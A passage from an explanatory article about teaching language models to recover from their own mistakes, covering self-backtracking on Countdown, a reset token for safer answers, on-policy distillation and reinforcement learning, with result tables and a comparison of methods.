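Half of the 500,000 training examples were correct solutions. The other half were correct up to some point, then had a bad step and a special backtrack token. The bad step could lead away from the target, contain a calculation error or use a number that wasn't available. As in SequenceMatch, the model learned to predict the backtrack token but not the mistake before it.

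At test time, the program samples several solutions at once. When one contains the backtrack token, the program can remove the last step and try again from there. It then returns the solution with the lowest perplexity. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Training and decoding | Correct solutions |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only, greedy decoding | 28.6% |
| With backtracking examples, greedy decoding | 28.9% |
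| With backtracking examples, 32 samples, no going back | 70.7% |
| With backtracking examples, 32 samples, going back once | 73.5% |

Going back contributed only about 3 points of the large total gain. Most of the gain came from sampling many solutions, dropping those the model had marked as bad and choosing among the rest. The backtrack token seems more useful as a warning than as a way to repair a solution. The table also lacks a fair comparison with an ordinary model that samples 32 solutions and picks one by perplexity. The closest alternative used a separate reward model to choose among eight samples and reached 41.3 percent.

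Going back more than once added little, because the new attempts were too similar. The larger Llama-3.2-3B did worse, with 64.1 percent at best. It made fewer calculation errors but reached the target less often.

The researchers also trained the 1-billion-parameter model on its own successful solutions. One round of this training improved greedy decoding by about 40 percentage points, so the model no longer needed the search to do well. This suggests that backtracking may be most useful for finding training examples that teach the model to make fewer mistakes in the first place.

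### Starting again

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) used a similar idea to stop harmful answers. Its models can produce a reset token. The program then hides everything the model has written so far from the user, and the model writes a new answer. Unlike in SequenceMatch, the rejected text stays in the model's prefix, where it can help the model avoid the same mistake.

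With Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers to 1,033 harmful requests fell from 5.3 to 1.5 percent. After training only on examples of harmful openings followed by a reset and a safe answer, the model used the reset token on just 0.2 percent of the requests. This rose to 49.9 percent only after preference alignment with pairs of answers in which a reset was sometimes the better choice and sometimes the worse one.

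Many of those resets were unnecessary, because fewer than 6 percent of the original model's answers were unsafe. On these requests, users waited about a second longer to see the first word. On ordinary questions, the models almost never reset.

Neither this study nor the Countdown experiment tested a random token. Reset and backtrack tokens also act on text the model wrote, but a random-token test puts the mistake in the prompt, so *copper* would still be there if the model restarted its answer.

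### Feedback on the model's own text

In on-policy distillation, a smaller model generates text and learns to match a larger teacher model's next-token probabilities at every position in that text. This is close to DAgger, with the teacher as the expert, and it supplies the corrections that web pages lack. If the smaller model writes *nine* where *eight* was right, the teacher's probabilities show how a better model would continue after *nine*. The method is limited by how well the teacher itself can recover. A teacher trained purely by maximum likelihood might have no good continuation after *copper* either.

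Reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a complete answer. If a model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right result, the reward makes both the mistake and the correction more likely, as with ZAYA1-8B's stray tokens. Over many answers, the mistake should become rarer, but only if the model sometimes fails to recover, so that answers containing the mistake fail more often.

Both methods train the model almost entirely on mistakes it makes itself. If a model gives *copper* a probability of one in ten million after "every morning at", it will pick that word about once in ten million attempts, far too rarely for training to teach it how to recover. Any ability to handle a random token would have to carry over from more ordinary mistakes. Reasoning models have recovered from inserted random characters, which suggests that some of this ability does carry over, but those experiments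 did not compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

### What is in use

The methods differ in the mistakes they include in training and in how directly anyone has tested them on random tokens:

| Method | Mistakes in training | Response it teaches | Test with random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SequenceMatch | Random tokens and the model's own text | Delete the token | A few printed samples |
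| Self-correction in *Reviser* | Tokens from nearby text | Delete the token | Yes, deleted 14–19% of the time |
| Scheduled sampling | The model's own tokens | Carry on with the real text | None in Cen and colleagues' experiments |
| Unlikelihood training | The model's own repetition | Avoid repeating | None in the Llama-2-7b comparison |
| Self-backtracking | Constructed wrong steps | Reject the step | No |
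| On-policy distillation | The model's own text | Continue as the teacher would | None known |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own text | Whatever earns the reward | Only related tests on reasoning models |

Of these methods, reinforcement learning is clearly in wide use in 2026. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook lists it among the normal stages of post-training, and developers use it to train many reasoning models. Developers also use on-policy distillation to transfer abilities from large models to smaller ones. Methods with a backspace or backtrack token appear to be used only in research, and no major assistant is known to use them.

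One likely reason is that SequenceMatch multiplied the training time, and its gain was small in the larger model. Another is that a backspace the model can use any number of times does not fit easily into standard post-training, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues limited their models to a single reset. Deletion is also awkward for an assistant that displays its answer as it writes, because words would disappear from the screen. A reasoning model can write "wait" and correct itself without any new action, although the mistake then stays in its prefix.
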